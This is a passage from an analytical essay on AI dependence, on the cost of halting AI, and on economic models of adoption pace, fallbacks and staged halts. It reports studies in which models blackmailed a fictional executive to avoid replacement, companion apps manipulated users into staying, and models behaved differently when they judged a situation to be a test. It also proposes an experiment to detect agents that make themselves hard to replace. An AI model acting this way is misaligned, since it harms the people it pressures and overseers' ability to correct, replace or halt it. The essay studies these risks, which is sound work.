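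In another set of requests, the user asks the chatbot to become, for example, a romantic partner or a financial adviser. Models lose points for agreeing or for failing to mention the danger of emotional dependence. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 percent, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. Evidently, a developer can build a chatbot that discourages such relationships and then lose that quality within a generation. However, a chatbot that agrees to the relationship is doing what the user asked.

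Each of these conversations had only one reply, whereas people come to rely on a system over weeks or months. The grading is also debatable. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the grading model agreed moderately with their average, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32, so they may not share one idea of what it means to support someone's agency.

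*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tests for dark patterns, design practices that manipulate users against their intentions, often for profit. Its 660 prompts cover six categories, including user retention and brand bias. A chatbot that favors its developer's brand may help the developer keep a customer without protecting itself. If the developer is about to replace the chatbot with its own newer model, a chatbot biased toward the brand should praise the new model, while one trying to stay in use should criticize it.

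Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In the study, GPT-4o posed as a user who chatted with characters on apps such as Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz and then tried to leave. Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot and pressing the user with questions that seemed to need an answer.

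A person who says goodbye wants to leave, so replies that try to keep them talking don't serve any task they set. These replies are still weak evidence about what the models themselves aim for, because it may be the company that wants to keep the user there. Keeping someone for another five minutes is also far from making them dependent on the app. The users who campaigned against GPT-4o's retirement were much closer to that kind of dependence.

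### Reliance in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, two of whose authors work at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. One rating covered reliance and dependency on a four-level scale, from using the AI as one tool among many to being unable to get through the day without it.

Severe dependency appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. For a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations, the volume the study uses for illustration, that is more than 10,000 a day. They probably involve fewer people, since someone who cannot get through the day without Claude will talk to it often. The ratings are also rough. Over 95 percent were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe."

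The study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or that the person hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate such potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. In one cluster of conversations, which ran to 50 to 100 exchanges or more, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the AI wrote word-for-word messages and told them when to send them. Some users later regretted sending the messages. But they had asked for them, so the behavior fails the test about the user's task.

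Programmers may depend on Claude much more than these figures imply. The study doesn't count lost skill as disempowerment unless the loss distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions. Its example is sailors who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. A programmer who has forgotten how to write code could therefore score zero. That programmer matters more for estimating C than someone who wants help with a text message.

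Disempowerment potential also seems to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released the first Claude 4 models. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, models of that generation scored much lower for social boundaries than earlier ones. The two results are consistent, but the evidence for the rise comes only from conversations that users chose to send as feedback, and the kind of user who does this may have changed. *Who's in Charge?* does not attribute the rise to any model.

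### How training on approval could do this without a plan

Developers commonly train a preference model to predict which replies people will like, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people like replies that make them more dependent, this process can train the chatbot to produce such replies. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave the more disempowering of two replies a higher score.

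Training can turn people's slight preference for one kind of reply into a strong tendency in a chatbot. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to say to her sister after a quarrel. The chatbot can write the message for her or ask what she wants her sister to understand. Suppose also that people prefer the finished message in 55 percent of comparisons, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of that reply by 55/45. A chatbot that starts by giving each reply half the time will then write the message 88 percent of the time after ten rounds.

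This process doesn't require the chatbot to know that the woman is becoming dependent on it, or to have any stake in whether she does. Real training is less crude, because developers now also use written principles and other signals, and they could use these to cancel the effect. Users may also simply like to defer to the chatbot, in which case a company that trained it to discourage deference would be overriding its customers' wishes.

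A habit learned this way should not grow stronger when the chatbot expects to be replaced, so the replacement test can distinguish it from a strategy. Whether the behavior is a habit or a strategy affects p but not C.

### Models that choose AI-written text

AI systems increasingly make choices for people, and those choices may also spread reliance on AI. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had language models choose between texts written by people and texts written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly favored the AI-written versions for products and academic papers. The study also recorded how often people favored those versions. This is a useful check for bias, because if people share the models' preference, the AI-written texts might just be better.

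The paper raises the concern that AI agents making economic decisions would discriminate against people in general and push human workers out of markets. Suppose the hospital's AI purchasing agent compares pairs of equally good bids, one written by a person and one by AI, and picks the AI-written bid 60 percent of the time. A supplier that writes its own bids wins 40 percent of these contests instead of 50, losing a fifth of the contracts it would otherwise have won, so it will soon have AI write its bids. Once every supplier does this, none has an advantage, but they have all let their bid writers go, and a halt to AI would cost each of them more than before.

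Whether this preference would help a misaligned system depends on whose text the models favor. If models preferred their own writing, a widely used model could lead suppliers to use it too. Researchers can check for this by tabulating the results by which model wrote the text and which model chose it, then looking for higher rates where the two match. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference of this kind in the data from *AI-AI Bias*. But Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models used as evaluators recognize and favor their own output, so the question remains open.

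If models share this bias, a misaligned model gains no more from it than competing models do, so the bias looks more like another pressure toward ordinary adoption than a way for the model to protect itself.

### Blackmail when replacement looms

The best evidence on how models respond to replacement comes from a 2025 Anthropic study that tested for blackmail and leaking secrets. Sixteen models from several developers each played an email agent at a fictional company. In the main version, the agent had instructions to serve American interests. It read emails saying that the company was abandoning this goal and that an executive would replace it later that day with a model that shared the company's new aims. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

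A second version kept the replacement but removed the conflict by assigning the agent no goal and giving its successor the same priorities. A control version removed both. Anthropic ran the first two versions 100 times on each model. The table gives the blackmail rates for six of the 16 models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
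| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anybody in the control version. When the threat of replacement was the only motive, nine of the 16 models blackmailed someone in at least a quarter of runs. This supports the premise that some systems act as if they had aims that shutdown would frustrate, though the premise doesn't hold for all of them. GPT-4.1 often used blackmail when its goal was at stake, but almost never when the only threat was its own replacement.

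The setting was highly artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged. Its researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to prevent its replacement. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and nobody who could overrule him was reachable. The affair and the replacement also appeared close together in a short text, which may have led models to use both, as the writer of a story would. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to get more harmful behavior from two Claude models, so the 96 percent rate is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. Most of the other developers' models also resorted to blackmail, which is more informative because nobody had tuned the prompts to them.

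Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether its situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in an evaluation. Artificial tests could understate the problem if those statements reflect how the model reached its decision, but Anthropic doubts anyone can yet verify that they do.

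The test's short time span is the more important limitation for the question of reliance. An agent that learns in the afternoon that it will be shut down that evening has no time to make a company dependent on it. It can give in or resist openly. Anthropic mentions that models might act over a longer period to head off a threat that is not yet imminent, but it did not test this.

The models in the study are also well over a year old. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use. By September 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) could refer to a recent wave of misalignment incidents, and it noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an earlier assessment by METR examined 44 documented incidents at four leading companies but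 left out indirect undermining of human control. That category could well include deliberate reliance-building.

### What METR's review can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment that affected their behavior everywhere. It also lists ways this could be wrong, for instance if models recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, or are misaligned only in circumstances that its tests did not reproduce.

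Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were unsure whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions.

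This reassurance applies only partly to reliance. A model with weak covert abilities would struggle to sabotage a laboratory unnoticed, but it needs hardly any concealment to accept more work or write code that only it can follow. However, making itself indispensable would require sustaining a plan across many separate conversations, which is harder than a single act of sabotage. Anthropic's argument is also mainly about how its own staff use the models. The company rates catastrophic harm from customers' use as comparatively unlikely, yet customers are the people who would become dependent.

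Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a model that scores well on an alignment test may have learned in training how to pass that kind of test. A low estimate of the risk is therefore reasonable for present models, but no measurement rules out that they deliberately encourage people to rely on them.

### An experiment that would test it

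None of the studies described here directly tests whether AI systems deliberately build reliance on themselves. A test would give an AI agent the same tasks with and without telling it that it will be replaced, then measure how easily someone else could take over the work. The tasks should give the agent real freedom in how it works, such as writing a hospital's billing program, setting up the nurses' schedule or keeping notes on how a ward runs.

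The researchers would randomly assign each task to one of two groups. Before starting, the agent reads some office emails. In one group, an email mentions that a rival supplier's model will take over next month, while in the other, an email of the same length says that the agent will stay. The researchers then plant a fault in each program and record how long programmers take to repair it, without telling them which group the program came from. They also check that programs from both groups work equally well, so that they don't mistake hurried work for a strategy.

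Suppose repairs take four hours on average when the agent expects to stay, with a standard deviation (σ) of two hours, and the researchers want to detect an increase (δ) of one hour. To have an 80 percent chance of finding it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they need

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

tasks in each group, or about 63. The repairs would take programmers roughly 570 hours in all, a trivial expense for any of the companies concerned.

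A helpful agent that learns it will be replaced should write clearer notes and simpler code for its successor, so repairs should get faster. If they get slower, there are few innocent explanations. If 5 percent of safe models and 60 percent of dangerous ones would produce slower repairs, observing them has a Bayes factor of 12 and raises a 1 percent probability of danger to about 11 percent. With L at 100 and q at 0.8, as before, that is just enough to justify a halt that costs 8, and far from enough for one that costs 40. If repairs don't get slower, the probability falls only to about 0.4 percent.

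This comparison would miss an agent that makes every program hard to maintain, whatever it has read. To catch it, the researchers could vary whether the agent would benefit from being hard to replace. Some agents would read that the hospital keeps any system that is expensive to replace, and others that it changes suppliers every year regardless of expense. If the first group's code were harder to maintain, that would suggest the agents were responding to the incentive.

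The agent might still recognize the emails as part of a test. Developers retire models every few months, so they could avoid this problem by using real work and a real retirement. They would tell a randomly chosen half of a model's working copies the retirement date some weeks ahead, tell the other half nothing, and compare how long the next model needs to take over the work from each half.

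## Whether to adopt AI more slowly or make halting cheaper

If each year of adoption makes a later halt more expensive, a society can respond in three ways. It can restrain adoption now and give up some of the benefits. It can adopt AI freely and pay for fallbacks that keep C, the cost of a halt, low. Or it can accept the rising cost and rely on learning through use whether AI is dangerous. Economists have built formal models of restraint and of learning from use. There is much less theory about fallbacks, but banks, airlines and hospitals have used parts of this approach for years.

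### Four models of how fast to go

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. In simplified notation, a sector should adopt the new technology when

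yearly gain > p × λ × η × D.

Here p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is dangerous, and η is the chance that the sector cannot return to the old technology. D is how much worse off the sector would be, over all later years, if it were stuck with the dangerous technology instead of returning to the old one.

In their numerical example, p starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is one half. The product of the three is 0.5 percent, so a sector should adopt the technology only if D is less than 200 times the yearly gain. Each year without a disaster lowers p. After 20 such years, p is about 8 percent and the limit on D has risen to about 475 times the yearly gain.

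The best pace is therefore slow at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, then under their formula about 3 percent of sectors should use the new technology after 20 years, 29 percent after 30, and all of them after a little over 40. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

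The model's weakest assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. In the model, a society that adopted no AI for 20 years would become as confident as one that used it everywhere. The model also keeps η at one half however long a sector has used the technology, although a hospital probably finds it harder to go back as its staff forget their old methods.

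Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm becomes visible only in use. His model has two periods, and wider adoption in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 but also causes damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and ignore discounting. If people learned nothing from using AI, they should adopt it only when the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If they do learn, and can reverse their decision, they should adopt it everywhere as long as that probability is below 40 percent. At 30 percent, they expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, but have a 70 percent chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second.

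The table gives the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 67% |
| 26% | None | All | 47% |
| 35% | None | All | None |

If people cannot reverse a decision to adopt AI, they should adopt it in two-thirds of the economy when the probability of harm is 20 percent. At 26 percent, they should still adopt it in nearly half, purely to learn whether it is harmful. Changing one assumption about learning lowers both rates to zero. If waiting one period would reveal the harm just as well as adopting AI, people should not adopt it at all in the first period.

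Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which people can notice and survive. His model is least suited to a misaligned system that behaves well until people depend on it. Wide use of such a system would produce no warning in the first period, and people would mistake its good behavior for evidence of safety.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that people learn about both by waiting and by using it. A regulator oversees a company that knows more about the technology than the regulator does, and that gains more from success or loses less from harm than society does. They prove that an adjustable speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how large the technology may grow in each period, and the regulator moves the cap as information arrives. A regulator might allow a system into 10 percent of hospitals in the first year,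 and into 30 percent in the second if no serious fault appears.

The proof relies on the company being keener to expand than society is. If even the company stays below the limit, it has probably learned something that would make society hold back too. Society therefore does at least as well as it would if the regulator set the pace directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to change partway through.

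They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. The model also assumes that the technology can never shrink, so halting only stops its growth. The model therefore leaves out the source of most of C, which is taking AI out of hospitals that already use it.

In the model in Gan's (2026) *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, researchers use time to make the technology safer, whereas in the other three models people use it to find out whether the technology is dangerous. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) A regulator promises a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and, to keep a rival from taking the lead, a deadline for each stage of AI development. Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides.

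Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Without safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. This would take about 17 months even if a lab devoted all its computing power to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, including a 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

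At 69 percent, one policy can do this, in which the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its models at the original pace. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

Despite that 13 percent figure, the policy would be seriously difficult for anyone who depends on AI, because customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, which to them would be a halt. Gan counts the value of the missing services but not the extra harm of losing them in a hospital that has dismissed its radiologist. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another version of the policy loses only 4.1 percent of five-year value, though customers still lose about half the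 value of the first two years. The model's weakest point is that, as Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### What people can learn by waiting

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about whether a society that holds back from adopting AI still learns about its harms. The answer probably depends on the harm. Researchers can look for hidden faults in a model before anyone buys it, but they can't observe a hospital's doctors losing skill until the hospital uses the system. A system's plan to behave well until people depend on it would be hard to detect either way, because laboratory tests might not reveal it and wide use might reveal it too late. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant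 harm. That is some evidence for learning from use, but it comes from years when people depended on AI much less.

Trials offer a middle course. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or try it in a restricted setting, and then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) also prefers small experiments to a pause. Trials are better at revealing danger than at measuring C. A trial in five hospitals could show that doctors lose skill, but not what happens when every hospital needs temporary nurses in the same week.

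### How likely must bad news be?

None of the four models lets a user become harder to extract the longer it relies on AI. A small example can include this. Suppose that adopting AI fully now gains a society 10 compared with holding back, but raises the cost of a later halt from 5 to 30. The calculation assumes that:

- bad news arrives with probability r before the second period, and is equally likely whichever choice the society made;
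- bad news proves that AI is dangerous, and no bad news means that it is safe;
- no harm occurs before the news arrives;
- L is 100 and q is 0.8, as before;
- a society that held back can adopt AI fully in the second period and gain as much from it as one that adopted it earlier;
- people halt AI whenever that has the lower expected loss, and they neither discount the future nor pay extra to avoid risk.

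After bad news, both societies halt AI, because the losses from halting, 5 and 30, are both below qL, which is 80. The society that adopted fully loses 25 more by halting. Restraint is therefore better if 25r exceeds 10, which means the probability of bad news, r, must be above 40 percent.

Weaker evidence raises this figure. A society should halt AI once the probability of danger exceeds 6.25 percent if C is 5, or 37.5 percent if C is 30. When the probability is between these thresholds, only the restrained society, with C at 5, halts. The table does not assume that bad news proves AI is dangerous.

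| Probability of danger after bad news | Does each society halt? | Extra loss from having adopted fully | How likely bad news must be for restraint to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Only the restrained one | 3 | Restraint never wins |
| 20% | Only the restrained one | 11 | 91% |
| 30% | Only the restrained one | 19 | 53% |
| 100% | Both | 25 | 40% |

With these numbers, restraint usually isn't worthwhile, and a larger catastrophe doesn't change that as long as both societies would halt. If L were 10,000, both would still halt given proof of danger, and the difference between them would still be 25.

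The result is very different if dependence makes officials refuse a halt they should order. With L at 100, the society that adopted fully then loses 100 instead of 50, and restraint is better once the chance of bad news exceeds about 13 percent. With L at 10,000, that threshold falls to about 1 in 800. The case for slowing adoption therefore depends less on how much a halt would lose society than on whether the prospect of that loss would keep officials from ordering one.

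Gans's objection also applies here. Suppose the restrained society, having used AI less, has only an even chance of discovering the danger in time. If AI is dangerous, that society's expected loss is 62.5, compared with 50 for the society that adopted fully and halted. Restraint is then the worse choice at every value of r.

Full adoption with fallbacks can be better than either full adoption without them or restraint. Suppose a society adopts AI fully but spends 1 on fallbacks that reduce the cost of a halt from 30 to 10. If proof of danger is 10 percent likely, the expected value of full adoption is 8 with fallbacks and 7 without them, while that of restraint is −0.5. The fallbacks are worth buying if proof of danger is more than 5 percent likely. They may also make it easier for officials to order a halt, which this calculation leaves out.

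### Several suppliers and trained people

A hospital that keeps a second AI supplier pays for another contract and for testing a system it seldom uses. Many firms already keep more than one supplier, and the Pentagon did the same after removing Claude. Suppliers may share a fault, so those that build their models differently offer better protection than several with similar models.

Alternative designs may not survive unless someone funds them. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recalls that light-water nuclear reactors took the lead because developers chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer. Other designs fell behind, and when safety concerns grew after the Three Mile Island accident, construction of new nuclear plants stopped rather than switching to another design.

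But Gans also finds a reason to do the opposite: a government could put more research money into the leading technology until it is worth using even if it proves harmful. In effect, this makes the technology indispensable on purpose. It can make sense in his model because the harm is at most twice the value of one step of technical progress, but it would be a terrible way to prepare for a system that might escape human control.

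When an AI system is trying to make the hospital more reliant on it, a second supplier helps only if the hospital can move its records, instructions and working knowledge to that supplier's system. The hospital should therefore store these in a form that the first system doesn't control, and give the second system a share of the real work.

Keeping people in practice also protects against faults that all suppliers share. The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, and the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015. The main drawback is lost output. In Park, Kim and Han's simulation, reserving a fifth of tasks for people lowered C by only about 17 percent, so a token amount of practice will not help much.

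Trained people can cost much less when they are shared. The invented hospital's on-call radiologist cost $300,000 a year, while its expected losses from breakdowns were $120,000. If five such hospitals share one radiologist, each pays $60,000, and the contract saves them money even without a halt. In a year-long halt, the radiologist would get about 120 calls. One person could handle most of them, but not two at the same time.

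A misaligned system can do little to stop a doctor from reading scans, but it could steer easy ones to the doctor so that the doctor learns little from the practice. People should choose the scans themselves or choose them at random.

### Exit plans and rehearsals

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for suppliers of computing services that support their important functions. A firm must be able to leave such a supplier without disrupting its own business or harming its service to clients. It must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data.

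Such planning mostly takes staff time, and firms are tempted to save that time by doing only the paperwork. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports that many firms' programs fail to show that the service would keep running through a move away from the supplier. Legal teams often finish early and leave operations staff with an unworkable timetable. DORA covers leaving a supplier, so a bank could meet its requirement by planning to switch from one frontier AI model to another. A plan for a halt would have to name people or older software as the replacement. If a system might be trying to deepen reliance on itself, people should write and test the plan without its help.

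Rehearsals show whether such plans work. Netflix built a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Many hospitals practice working on paper in case their electronic records fail. At the invented hospital, four days a year without the note-writing system would take an extra 400 hours of doctors' time, but the managers would learn how much of the work the staff can still do without it.

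A one-day rehearsal, like a short outage, misses problems that build up slowly. A hospital could learn more by running one ward without AI for a month, starting with a ward where mistakes are unlikely to kill anyone. Rehearsals reveal dependence whether or not a system created it on purpose, so they are one of the better defenses against a system that tries to make itself indispensable. But a system that knew the date could finish urgent work beforehand and make the stoppage look easy, so managers should keep the date from it.

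### Staged halts and triggers agreed in advance

A government can also make a halt cheaper by carrying it out in stages. Under the Montreal Protocol, an agreement to protect the ozone layer, rich countries had until 1996 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which were used in refrigerators, and developing countries had until 2010. Gans notes that regulation also encouraged research into substitutes. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow some steps short of a shutdown, such as throttling a system.

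A staged halt prolongs the danger. Suppose that an immediate halt costs 30 and prevents the harm with a probability of 0.8, while a staged one costs 15 and prevents it with a probability of 0.6. With L at 100, a staged halt is the best choice when the probability of danger is between 25 and 75 percent. Above 75 percent, an immediate halt is better. Staging works poorly against a system that might resist, because it gives the system notice. If officials suspect that a system might resist, they should first stop the systems with the most access to other computers, even if losing them would be very disruptive.

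A trigger agreed in advance commits people to act at a set level of evidence, before they are under pressure to wait. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and close for the day if it falls 20 percent. The 7 percent trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020. For AI, Gan describes an AI Futures Project proposal to cap the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. Share prices are public, but assessors could disagree widely about the risk from a model, and a misaligned system that knew the limit could try to appear just below it.

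Rising dependence can also make a trigger unwise to obey. Suppose legislators set a trigger at a 6.25 percent probability of danger, when a halt costs 5. By the time the evidence supports a probability of 20 percent, a halt costs 30. The expected loss is then 34 if officials obey the trigger and 20 if they ignore it. Officials would be right to want an exemption, and would probably get one. A trigger for halting AI is therefore credible only if something else keeps the cost of halting low.

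Regulators could add a second trigger based on dependence. If a rehearsal showed that staff could do less than, say, 70 percent of the work without AI, the hospital could not hand over any more tasks until staff improved. This would adjust the speed of adoption according to C. It would even give a system that sought more work a reason to keep itself replaceable, provided it could not fake the results.

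### Would those who pay fall behind?

Firms and countries that don't pay for fallbacks may outcompete those that do. Suppose two companies each keep 3 percent of revenue as profit, and one then starts spending 1 percent of revenue on fallbacks. It has to give up a third of its profit or raise its prices. If customers mostly choose the cheaper company, the careful one may disappear, along with its trained staff.

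Some fallbacks pay for themselves. If a serious outage comes once every five years and costs an unprepared company 5 percent of a year's revenue, a fallback that prevents that loss breaks even at 1 percent of revenue a year. But a fallback that can cope with a halt may cost more than outages alone would justify.

A rule that applies to everyone deals with this better. DORA puts every bank it covers under the same duty, so none can undercut another by skipping its exit plan. A tax could have a similar effect. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a firm will adopt a new technology at the right time if it pays a tax equal to the expected harm it would do to others. This tax is proportional to η, the chance that the firm can't go back. If a firm could show in rehearsals that its η was 0.1 instead of 0.5, its tax would fall by four-fifths, and the saving might cover the cost of its fallbacks.

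Countries have no common government to impose such a rule. However, fallbacks cost a country much less than slowing its AI companies would, since keeping a radiologist at a hospital, for example, does not delay the next model. If the United States spent a tenth of the roughly $325 billion a year that AI saves its workers, fallbacks would cost it about 0.1 percent of its economy. The leading country may also be able to delay development somewhat without losing its lead, since the AI Futures Project estimates, according to Gan, that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan treats that lead as fixed, though, and a rival that saw the leader slow down might speed up. A cautious country can also learn from accidents in countries that adopt AI faster, although Gans warns that if every country waits for others to experiment, too few will.

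The objection is strongest for armed forces. A military that goes back to human analysts while its enemy keeps using AI could lose a war, and that loss is part of C. No military could afford enough trained analysts to process a thousand potential targets a day. For that kind of dependence, an agreement for both sides to stop using AI would probably lower C more than any fallback one side could buy.
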